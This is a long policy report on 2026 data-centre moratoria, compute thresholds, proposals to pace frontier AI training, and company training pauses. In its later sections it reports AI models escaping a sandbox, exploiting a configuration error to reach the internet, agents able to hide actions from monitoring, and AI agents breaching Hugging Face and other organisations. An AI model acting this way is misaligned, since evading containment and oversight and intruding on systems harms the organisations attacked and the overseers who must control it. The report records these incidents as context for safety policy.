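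Local law determines whether voters can challenge a tax deal. In April voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 66% to 34% to require the city to seek their approval for large tax-financing districts. Katzenberger (2026) writes in *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum* that this appeared to be the first municipal vote of its kind. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents had no right to a referendum on a data centre's incentives, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The same page also lists a petition in Joplin, Missouri, that failed because campaigners collected only 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, and one in Marana, Arizona, that the clerk rejected because it lacked legal descriptions of the land.

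### The ballot measures of 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents rejected an initiative to slow industrial developments such as AI data centres (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'*). Ohio held 21 of the votes, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The movement had grown quickly since August, when Ballotpedia News (2026) listed only eight certified local measures for the whole year. More than half of the November measures began as citizens' initiatives, and 77% of voters sided against data-centre development, according to Mother Jones.

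Published counts of these measures differ, mainly because they cover different dates. Lundry's total of 47 matches the count in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), which covers the year up to 13 November. Of those 47 measures, 46 went against development. The counts also differ in what they include. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes both measures that are explicitly about data centres and general voter-approval rules written to stop a data centre. The 41 measures in Talking Points Memo's account include a Kansas vote on battery storage. Trackers must also decide which side won. Ballotpedia records a result in favour of limits when voters approve a restriction or reject a measure that would have helped a developer.

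The measures vary greatly in strength, and some headlines obscured this. Despite its title, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts only six places that specifically banned construction and halted all planned facilities. However, WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports twelve charter amendments against very large ("hyperscale") facilities in Ohio alone.

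| Type of measure | Example | What a developer can still do | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the city charter | Edgewater, Florida | Build in another town | Stanciuc |
| Ban on the largest sites | Twelve Ohio cities | Build smaller sites | WVXU |
| Ten-year ban on sites using over 100,000 gallons of water a day | A Kansas community | Use a cooling system that needs less water | The New Republic |
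| Temporary moratorium | 180 days in Maine | Wait | Talking Points Memo |
| Required public vote | Port Washington, Wisconsin | Campaign for approval, or forgo the tax terms | Ballotpedia |
| Conditions on tax breaks | Perry, Ohio | Accept the conditions, or forgo the tax break | WVXU |

Advisory questions, which Redbud Consulting also counts, leave the decision with officials.

Limits on electricity use affect AI more than other computing. *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) notes that the largest proposed facilities are for training or running AI models. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution would have banned data centres above 25 megawatts statewide. Its backers needed 413,487 signatures by July, and it was not among the measures on the November ballot, all of which were local. Epoch AI's figures imply that Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B drew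 around 30 megawatts, so a 25-megawatt limit would keep each site below the power draw of a leading training cluster from 2024.

Voters can also remove officials who support data centres. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts, voters recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

The industry then had a rare win in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters on 1 December allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre, as Platt reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The bonds are part of a tax arrangement in which the city finances the land and equipment, leases them to companies tied to the project, and collects agreed payments instead of taxes. The vote was not directly about whether to build, and the developer, Serverfarm, had begun construction months earlier.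 Voters may be more willing to support a data centre already under construction than a proposed one.

Two more places were to vote in December. Hollis, Maine, was to decide on the 8th whether to impose a 180-day pause on data centres of at least 2,500 square feet. Mandan, North Dakota, was to decide on the 15th whether to ban those that use 25 megawatts or more.

City councils also adopt moratoria without a public vote. Denton, Texas, approved a 90-day pause in early December so officials could rewrite their rules, and Fort Worth was considering the same. In Colorado, Brighton's council doubled a proposed six-month pause to a year after hours of public comment. A 90-day pause by itself has little effect on a developer, because a data centre takes one to two years to build. The effect is larger if the council then adopts a permanent ban or if neighbouring towns follow.

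### What states have done

State legislatures used to compete for data centres. Bernard, who tracks data centre bills for an environmental justice group, compares two sets of them in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026). Incentives for development appeared in about 98 of 308 bills (32%) from the years before summer 2025 and in about 54 of 473 bills (11%) from the 2026 legislatures. Almost 90% of the newer bills tried to investigate or reduce the problems that data centres cause.

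Few of those bills became law. By the end of July 2026, state legislatures had adopted 47 measures, of which 16 imposed new regulations, 9 cut existing incentives and 12 called for data or a study. Bernard doubts that studies, modest rules and smaller tax breaks will slow construction much. Legislators treat data centres as buildings that use water and power, and he finds that their bills almost entirely ignore AI itself, even though many activists worry about it.

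Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Maine came closest to enacting one. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have paused construction of data centres of 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, thinks the veto encouraged opponents to turn to local ballots, though Port Washington voted before the veto.

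On 21 September, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. The regulator's air permits cover the generators that back up a site or supply its power, so a halt affects developers even where the land is zoned and the grid has spare capacity. In the third quarter, when the order came, three of the four markets where tenants took the most data centre capacity were in Texas, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), which summarises a report by the consultancy DatacenterHawk.

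Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, has promised a moratorium that would last until legislators passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, according to Stanciuc. If they do so before their session ends in mid-2027, Texas will have held up new permits for about nine months in total. Texas sites account for a quarter of the US capacity due by 2030. Even if all of them opened late, the temporary loss would equal about two months of growth in training compute. If the session ends without the laws, the delay could last much longer, because the next regular session is in 2029. The governor can call a special session but cannot force legislators to agree.

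The effect also depends on whether a moratorium covers projects already under construction. In Texas, these include the 1,820-megawatt Stargate Frontier and the 6,400-megawatt Nexus Hubbard, which is meant mostly for Anthropic. Pauses on new permits commonly spare such projects, and a moratorium that did so would mostly affect training runs in 2028 and later. One that stopped them would affect particular AI companies much sooner.

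Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has fewer direct powers over construction. Counties control zoning, and voters elect the utility commissioners, so a binding statewide pause would probably need a law. She can press the legislature to pass one and refuse to sign new tax breaks. The new majority on the utility commission may have more influence over construction than she does.

A governor can also attach conditions to construction without stopping it, as Pennsylvania's governor did by executive order in August. Such conditions favour the richest developers, who also train the largest models.

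Goldman Sachs says that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity, though a restriction could be as mild as Pennsylvania's.

### The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in the Senate and House. It would impose a national moratorium that could not be lifted until Congress adopted comprehensive AI safety laws and broad protections for workers. The bill also contains measures to protect local communities. Bernard calls it one of the most severe proposals in the country.

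These conditions distinguish the bill from state and local moratoria. Denton's pause ends after 90 days, and Hinojosa's would end when Texas has laws on water and power. The national moratorium would end only when Congress had regulated AI, so the supply of sites would become leverage over AI companies. They could no longer expand in the United States by satisfying each town in turn, and would have a reason to support safety laws they now oppose. But if Congress failed to agree on those laws, the moratorium would continue indefinitely and, unlike the loss of a single project, would reduce the growth of compute year after year.

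The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. None of the 43 bills on data centres introduced in the Congress of 2025–26 had passed by the end of July, and only 14 of them proposed new regulations. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. The Democratic majority improves the bill's prospects in committee. The Alabama Reflector reported in November that some leading House Democrats were urging a national moratorium. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that decides which bills reach the House floor, called for "an immediate change to the status quo".

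Trump could still veto the bill, and Democrats might prefer something milder. Republicans in Congress have mostly limited their support to rules that make data centres cover their own power costs, an approach the White House endorsed in a voluntary pledge. A law on power costs is therefore a more likely compromise than a moratorium.

### How much construction opponents have stopped

Three organisations track data centre projects affected by local opposition, but they use different criteria. Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, includes delays in its count. Heatmap counts cancellations that followed sustained local opposition (Heatmap News, *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). Relae counts projects that stopped because of community pushback, and its figures are reported in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026).

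| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September | Cancelled | – | At least $260 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September | Cancelled | – | About $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

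All three trackers show a sharp rise from 2025. Data Center Watch's total for the first quarter of 2026 roughly matched the whole of 2025. Heatmap found that cancellations in the third quarter were worth more than all of the previous year's, and Relae counted 16 projects, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. The trackers do not agree on a trend within 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch's figure fell by almost half in the second quarter. One or two huge projects can change a quarterly total substantially.

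Of the 16 failed projects in Relae's breakdown, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four more through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Companies may also withdraw for commercial reasons, so trackers have to judge how much opposition contributed. *Amazon Just Walked Away From a $427 Million Data Center Plan* (Ehsan, 2026) attributes Amazon's decision to drop the Virginia project to neighbours who had fought it.

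Comparing Heatmap's total with the $800 billion or more that the largest US technology companies were expected to spend on data centres and AI in 2026 exaggerates its size, because a cancelled project would have spread its cost over several years. However, some plans leave out the cost of chips. Piqua's data centre would cost $1 billion for up to 1.4 gigawatts, but enough chips to use that much power would cost tens of billions. Heatmap also considers its total an undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment and it leaves out some projects that state moratoria have stalled in Texas and New York.

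The more important distinction is between announced and financed projects. A developer can announce a data centre with an option on some land but no tenant, power or loan. Some propose several sites and build on whichever is approved first. Heatmap notes that projects are most likely to fail at this early stage. Losing one may remove very little of the compute that would otherwise have been built. A financed project usually has a tenant who has planned around it, so losing it would remove all of its planned compute.

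American banks now check local support and permits before they agree to lend for data centres, because they fear spending time on projects that opponents will stop, according to Dagens PS' *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. Stock investors have become warier too. In the third quarter, 138 funds sold all their data-centre shares and 119 bought in for the first time, according to CNA's *Investors cooled on data center stocks in third quarter, filings show* (2026). The difference is small among thousands of funds, and the filings don't include reasons for the trades.

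Capacity figures show no shortage of construction so far, and demand has not collapsed. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports, using DatacenterHawk's data, that data centre tenants leased a record 18 gigawatts worldwide in the third quarter. North America accounted for 13.5 gigawatts of that, also a record, in the same quarter that Heatmap counted $130 billion of cancellations. Worldwide, the capacity that landlords had built or leased in advance reached 77 gigawatts, up from 51 gigawatts in 2025. Leases signed in advance include buildings that do not exist yet, which opponents can still delay.

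Some planned capacity will be late. Goldman Sachs expects US data centres' power demand to rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027. It thinks only about 60% of the capacity planned for next year will start on schedule, and about 50% of the capacity planned for two years ahead. Political opposition is only one cause of the delays, along with shortages of power and equipment.

### From blocked sites to training compute

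A blocked site reduces training compute only if the developer cannot replace it, most simply with a site in another town or state. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, told WVXU that he hoped Ohio would not go so far as to send the industry elsewhere. Moving is easier for AI companies because they increasingly rent data centres. The largest cloud companies now lease 52 gigawatts of capacity and own 39. If a landlord loses a zoning vote, its tenant can look for another landlord that has approval.

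Only 1.8% of data centre capacity worldwide is vacant, down from 3.5% a year earlier. A company that loses a site therefore has to wait for a new building and compete with many others for it. As more states adopt restrictions, the remaining locations become more expensive and more likely to face opposition.

Companies can build abroad, but this takes chips and money out of the country, and Trump has threatened to penalise companies that do so. Foreign sites also face obstacles, such as those that halted two Google projects in Finland. European demand has nevertheless moved to places with more room. The Nordic countries now account for 49% of the capacity leased in Europe, compared with 23% for the five traditional centres, which include London and Frankfurt.

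Developers can avoid waiting for new transmission lines by installing gas turbines on site, and several have done so. But the turbines need air permits and give neighbours another reason to object. According to Tom's Hardware, xAI was criticised for running 59 gas turbines without permits to power its Colossus 2 data centre. In Texas, a halt on environmental permits could block both data centres and their turbines.

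AI companies can also move chips from serving customers to training. Suppose a company uses 40% of its compute for training and 60% for customers, and then loses a tenth of the total. It can keep training at its old level by cutting the compute for customers by a sixth. It would lose revenue and perhaps customers, but the next model would arrive on time. The company cannot repeat this every year, so moving chips protects it much better from a single loss than from slower growth.

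Suppose opponents block 20% of planned capacity and developers rebuild half of the blocked capacity elsewhere, leaving a lasting loss of 10%. If training compute falls in proportion, the delay is about 0.8 months when compute grows fivefold a year. Until the replacement sites open, the loss is the full 20%, a delay of about 1.7 months.

Slower growth matters more. If restrictions reduce growth in training compute from 5× to 4× a year, a hundredfold increase takes 3.32 years instead of 2.86, a delay of five and a half months. The delay lengthens for as long as the restrictions last.

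Opponents would have to stop a great deal of construction to slow growth in training compute to 4× a year. Goldman's forecast implies that the power US data centres use will grow about 1.46× a year to 2027. Training compute grows faster than power because chips become more efficient, runs last longer and companies devote more of their chips to training. If those trends continued unchanged, growth in power would have to fall to about 1.17× a year. That would mean about two-thirds of the extra capacity Goldman expects by 2027 was never built or replaced abroad. Losing half of it would reduce growth in training compute to 4.3× a year.

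The losses so far are well below that level, as the record leasing shows. But most cancelled projects would have opened in 2028 or later, and today's leases are weak evidence about those years. If the trackers still show losses rising in 2027, and those losses start to include financed projects, the slower-growth case will become more plausible.

### The case for moratoria, and the reply

Supporters of a pause argue that local governments need time to hire experts and write rules before making commitments that will last decades. Menomonie's officials signed non-disclosure agreements with a developer more than a year before residents learned of the project. The mayor later admitted that this was a mistake and that the city's small staff lacked the experience to handle it. Supporters can also cite a Cornell study in *Nature Energy*, described by CBS News, which found that the energy costs of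 AI data centres in 2025 fell hardest on lower-income rural households.

Moratoria also give communities bargaining power. Soon after the November votes, members of the industry group Infrastructure for America pledged to cover their own power costs and use less water. The timing suggests that the bans helped prompt the pledge. The group's spokesman, Steve Everly, argues that communities should adopt rules that address their specific concerns instead of bans.

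A moratorium also appeals to people who worry about AI itself, because it restricts something officials can see and measure, without requiring them to judge whether a model is dangerous. A national pause could give Congress time to decide how to regulate the models.

Critics argue that a moratorium regulates the wrong thing. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, stress the need to hold companies accountable. A ban on new buildings does not reveal what a model can do, and developers can still train on the chips they already have and put faster ones in existing buildings. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from data centres that already existed. Moratoria also restrict much computing unrelated to advanced AI, since cloud services still make up most of data centres' work.

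This objection is strong against local moratoria as a form of AI policy, but few towns adopt them for that purpose. A council that wants to protect its wells or limit noise can do so by refusing a site, even if the chips are installed elsewhere. The objection is much weaker against the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill, which would allow building to resume only once oversight is in place. The bill's weakness is political. Congress would not need a moratorium to pass comprehensive AI safety laws, and if it could not pass them, the country would be left with a ban on construction and no rules for the models.

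## Laws, proposals and company pauses that act on training runs

Refusing a data center site reduces training compute only indirectly, by keeping chips out of use. Governments and AI companies can also act directly on training runs. A compute threshold only triggers duties such as testing or reporting. An approval requirement makes a developer wait for permission before it trains or releases a model, and a compute cap sets a maximum amount of compute. American and European legislators have so far relied on thresholds, while approval requirements and caps are mostly proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training in 2026.

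### Compute thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first working compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal. Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The state enacted a milder law, SB 53, a year later.

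| Law | Status | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
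| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

The EU threshold is low by current standards. GPT-4 exceeded it in 2023, and Grok 4's training compute was about 50 times the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold but below the American ones.

None of these laws limits the size of a training run. A developer that carries out its duties under them may train with 10^27 FLOP or 10^29, and no other law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to set a maximum. The European Commission comes closest to being able to prohibit a run, because it can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model that poses a systemic risk, though by then the developer has already used the compute.

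Complying with these duties costs little compared with a training run. If a developer rents H100 chips for $2 an hour and runs them at 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, and a run the size of Grok 4's costs about $700 million. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites an estimate that companies in the EU spend up to $35,000 a year on complying with the AI Act, excluding certification and some other requirements. A frontier developer will spend far more, because it has to test its models for dangerous abilities. But even $20 million a year would be about 3% of the cost of the larger run. If the company bought 3% less compute to pay for it, its next model would arrive about a week late.

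Fines vary more than compliance costs. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the cost of the smallest run the law covers. The EU can fine a developer of such models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, twice the cost of the Grok 4-sized run.

### Whether thresholds catch the right models

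Legislators chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can check it afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies. However, compute is an imperfect guide to danger because it predicts a model's average error fairly smoothly, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. When OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early models could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. (Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored.) *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats a threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination but doesn't establish whether they are dangerous.

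One objection to compute thresholds is that they measure a shrinking part of what makes a model capable. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, while developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning and on generating synthetic training data. Lawmakers can respond by counting more stages. The EU AI Act counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), and California's law also counts later training. SB 1047 would have treated a model as new if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3×10^25 FLOP.

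Counting every stage of training still leaves out inference, the computing a finished model does when it answers users or carries out tasks. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each problem, or run thousands of copies together. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, and a training threshold doesn't account for the number of copies because running more of them doesn't change the compute used in training.

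Algorithmic efficiency also weakens a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will have an equally capable successor in three years that takes about 4×10^24, below even the European threshold. Regulators can lower the threshold, and the Commission can do so without a new act of parliament, but a lower threshold would cover many more small developers. Defenders of thresholds reply that the largest developers reach dangerous capabilities first, so duties on them give everyone else time to prepare before the capabilities spread. This argument is persuasive for a law about frontier models, but much less so for one meant to keep a particular capability out of circulation.

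Some critics would regulate developers instead of models. A company's security, its supervision of agents and its use of unreleased models all affect the risk, and duties that begin when a model goes on sale come too late for an accident during testing. A test based on spending would also be harder to avoid by dividing training into smaller runs. But it could miss a small company with a dangerous model, and it would need another criterion to exclude large companies that develop little AI. Legislators have tended to combine the two approaches, as California did with its revenue test. Anthropic proposed a similar combination in June 2026, which according to BestHub would cover models above 10^25 FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

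### Approval before release or training

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also goes beyond a threshold, saying the government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, included outside evaluation, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator could not stop a release.

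By November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted regulators to have some powers over training as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the general pace. Regulators could block the training or release of models above certain capability levels if their safeguards were inadequate, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. Amodei wants states to remain free to impose stricter rules.

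A power to block releases does not reduce the compute in a run, though it makes spending on the run riskier. A review before training would delay the run, but chips keep arriving while the developer waits, so the run can be larger when it starts. A two-month review before each run would delay every model by about two months but would not slow the growth of compute from one model to the next. Rejections would have a larger effect, because the developer would have to wait until its safeguards were good enough.

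In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports most of these principles but doubts that audits would have much force. He thinks companies could easily write risk reports that satisfy the law without reducing the risk, and says Anthropic already has one framework written for SB 53 and another for its own decisions. A regulator that can refuse permission needs enough expertise to know when to refuse it.

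### The AI Futures Project's proposals

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published the most detailed American proposals for restricting training. *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options for a period when AI does much of the work of AI research, and describes them as tentative and put together in about a week. The simplest could start with little preparation.

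That option is a temporary pause. The government would require companies to use 100% of their compute for external inference, so they could run existing models for outside customers but would have to leave any spare capacity idle. This would stop training but let companies keep earning revenue. The group sees two loopholes. Companies could generate training data in advance, and their human researchers could still find ways to run models more cheaply. It regards the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

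A longer-lasting version would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for improving models. A company that now uses half its compute for development would lose nine-tenths of that compute, a delay of about 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year. The delay would probably be shorter, because safety research can also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes this research would help as much as another 5% of compute, which would reduce the delay to a year. In either case, the cut would happen once, and development compute would then grow with the company's total compute.

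An AI company could evade the customer share by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and send the results back, or by training on its customers' conversations. The proposal would ban both, and auditors with access similar to an employee's would check how the chips were used.

The safety share depends on companies publishing their work, because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. If companies must publish their code and results, one that secretly pursues capabilities would pay for all the compute but share the benefit with its rivals. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start the share at around 5%, allow exceptions to publication for details such as a model's design, and raise the share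 once the system worked.

As an alternative to these shares, the group suggests that the government let companies use a model in AI research only once at least nine months have passed since it finished training. This would slow the improvement of AI methods by AI and give the public time with each model before developers used it to build the next, but it would not reduce the number of chips in a run. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate research might accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. To enforce it, auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research and when a model has finished training, which is difficult if developers keep updating it.

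The last option is a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible loss of control over AI, and the company would have to keep that chance below a maximum. The group's example is an average of 1% a month for each of three companies, which adds up to about 42% over 18 months. The group estimates that a full-speed race over the same period would carry a 75% risk, and thinks a US policy that kept the country ahead of China could reduce it to around 40%. If the slowdown lasted longer than 18 months, the monthly limit would have to be stricter to keep the total risk at about 42%. For comparison, US aviation rules require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight-hour.

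The AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best option in principle because it would reward companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. It could also delay progress at the most dangerous stage, while most of the delay from fixed compute shares would come earlier. But no one can reliably measure such a risk to within a percentage point, whereas compute shares are cruder but easier to audit. Companies would also press assessors for lower risk estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

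Critics reply that a US slowdown would give China the lead. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. By that estimate, the United States could pause for a limited time without losing its lead, and resume if China came close.

Members of the group all favour strict limits around the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some would start the limits now, while others think that would do little good. All support trials, including a safety share of 5 to 20%.

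### Tradable permits for compute

A government could also cap compute and let companies trade the right to use it, as many governments do with carbon emissions. The Bornstein and Bedi proposal would give large AI companies free annual allowances of electric power. Companies that used less than their allowance could sell the rest or save it for a later year, and those that exceeded it would pay heavy penalties.

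Their scheme covers only inference. They rejected a cap on compute for developing AI as harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research. In their model, a company gains less and less from each additional operation while paying a constant cost *a* for it. Without permits, its best choice of compute is

(*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

where *k* describes how quickly a model's errors fall as compute increases. A permit price *b* raises the cost of each operation to *a* + *b*, since a company that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it. If *k* is 1 and the permit costs as much as the operation, the company uses 29% less compute.

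That result covers a single year with fixed prices. The proposed allowances also rise with a company's output, so the scheme would only weakly limit the total in a growing industry. Because it makes inference more expensive but exempts training, companies could move chips to training. The AI Futures Project's customer share would instead move chips away from training.

A government could limit training runs directly by issuing permits for a fixed number of FLOP each year and reducing the number over time. But a rich company could buy most of the permits, so preventing one enormous run would also require a limit on individual runs or developers. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, effective compute would still triple each year under a constant cap.

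### Legal authority in the United States

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down almost immediately, though it concedes that some options may need Congress. The only statute it names is the Defense Production Act, as a possible way to control the supply of compute. A reader commenting on the project's post doubts that either that Act or an emergency-powers law provides a legal basis for such orders. The comment is not a legal opinion, but it identifies real problems.

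The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict transactions with a foreign connection after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. An American company training a model in Texas fits that description poorly, though government lawyers could point to theft by foreign powers. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to find new powers in the Act. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled 6–3 that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

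The Defense Production Act lets the president give defence contracts priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Biden's 2023 order used the Act more modestly, to collect information. The comment argues that Congress designed the allocation power to increase production, so an order to use data centres less would reverse its purpose. An order that reserved chips for defence research would fit the Act better than one that left them idle.

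Even with a valid statute, an agency usually has to publish a draft rule, consider comments and issue a final version, which the commenter says often takes 12 to 24 months. Companies could then ask a court to suspend the rule. He expects it to take four to six years to get from the start of a new law to an enforceable rule, too late for most of the group's forecasts. Another commenter objected that Congress can act very fast in an emergency, as it did after the attacks of September 2001 and during the Covid-19 pandemic. Both views are plausible, because a cap would take years in ordinary politics but a catastrophe could produce a crude one in weeks.

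Companies could agree on limits among themselves, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that some useful forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support. Companies also admit evaluators voluntarily and can withdraw their access, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to enter.

### The company pauses of 2026

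Without legal limits, the only recent halts to frontier training have been voluntary. OpenAI stopped some training twice. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company slowed its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios describe a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models OpenAI meant to release. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

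The September pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed reinforcement learning on those models and their internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had moved training and testing into offline environments, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. AI agents it set to attack the new defences found unknown flaws, including ways to reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed them.

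Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

Anthropic also slowed some work that summer, after its models breached three organisations during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It is unclear when all of that work resumed.

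Anthropic later postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said the company wanted to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

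| Company | Work stopped | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks | Ended |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Ended on 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Continuing |

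If training compute grows fivefold a year, a six-week delay is equivalent to a one-off loss of about 17% of it, and an 11-day delay to a loss of about 5%. These are upper estimates because the chips remain available for customers and experiments. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic also continued and will recover some of the time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January.

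Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, notes that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that its products continued to appear on schedule. The post nevertheless accepts that a delay took place. On 26 October, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

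At the same time, Anthropic adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wait far too short. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks in total, while the legal wait that Amodei proposes would add 12 to 18 months.

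### What companies and governments have promised

The phrase "pacing the frontier" became prominent through an open letter in the summer of 2026. In it, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists a report in The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The letter does not commit the signatories or their employers to train less, and any decision to use the tools would come later.

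Amodei's September essay went further, but only its first step bound anyone. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's to check its safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI then made the same commitment. The other steps were common limits among companies in democracies and an understanding with authoritarian governments, both of which depended on others. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". By November Anthropic was working with evaluators, but thezvi says companies have granted less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

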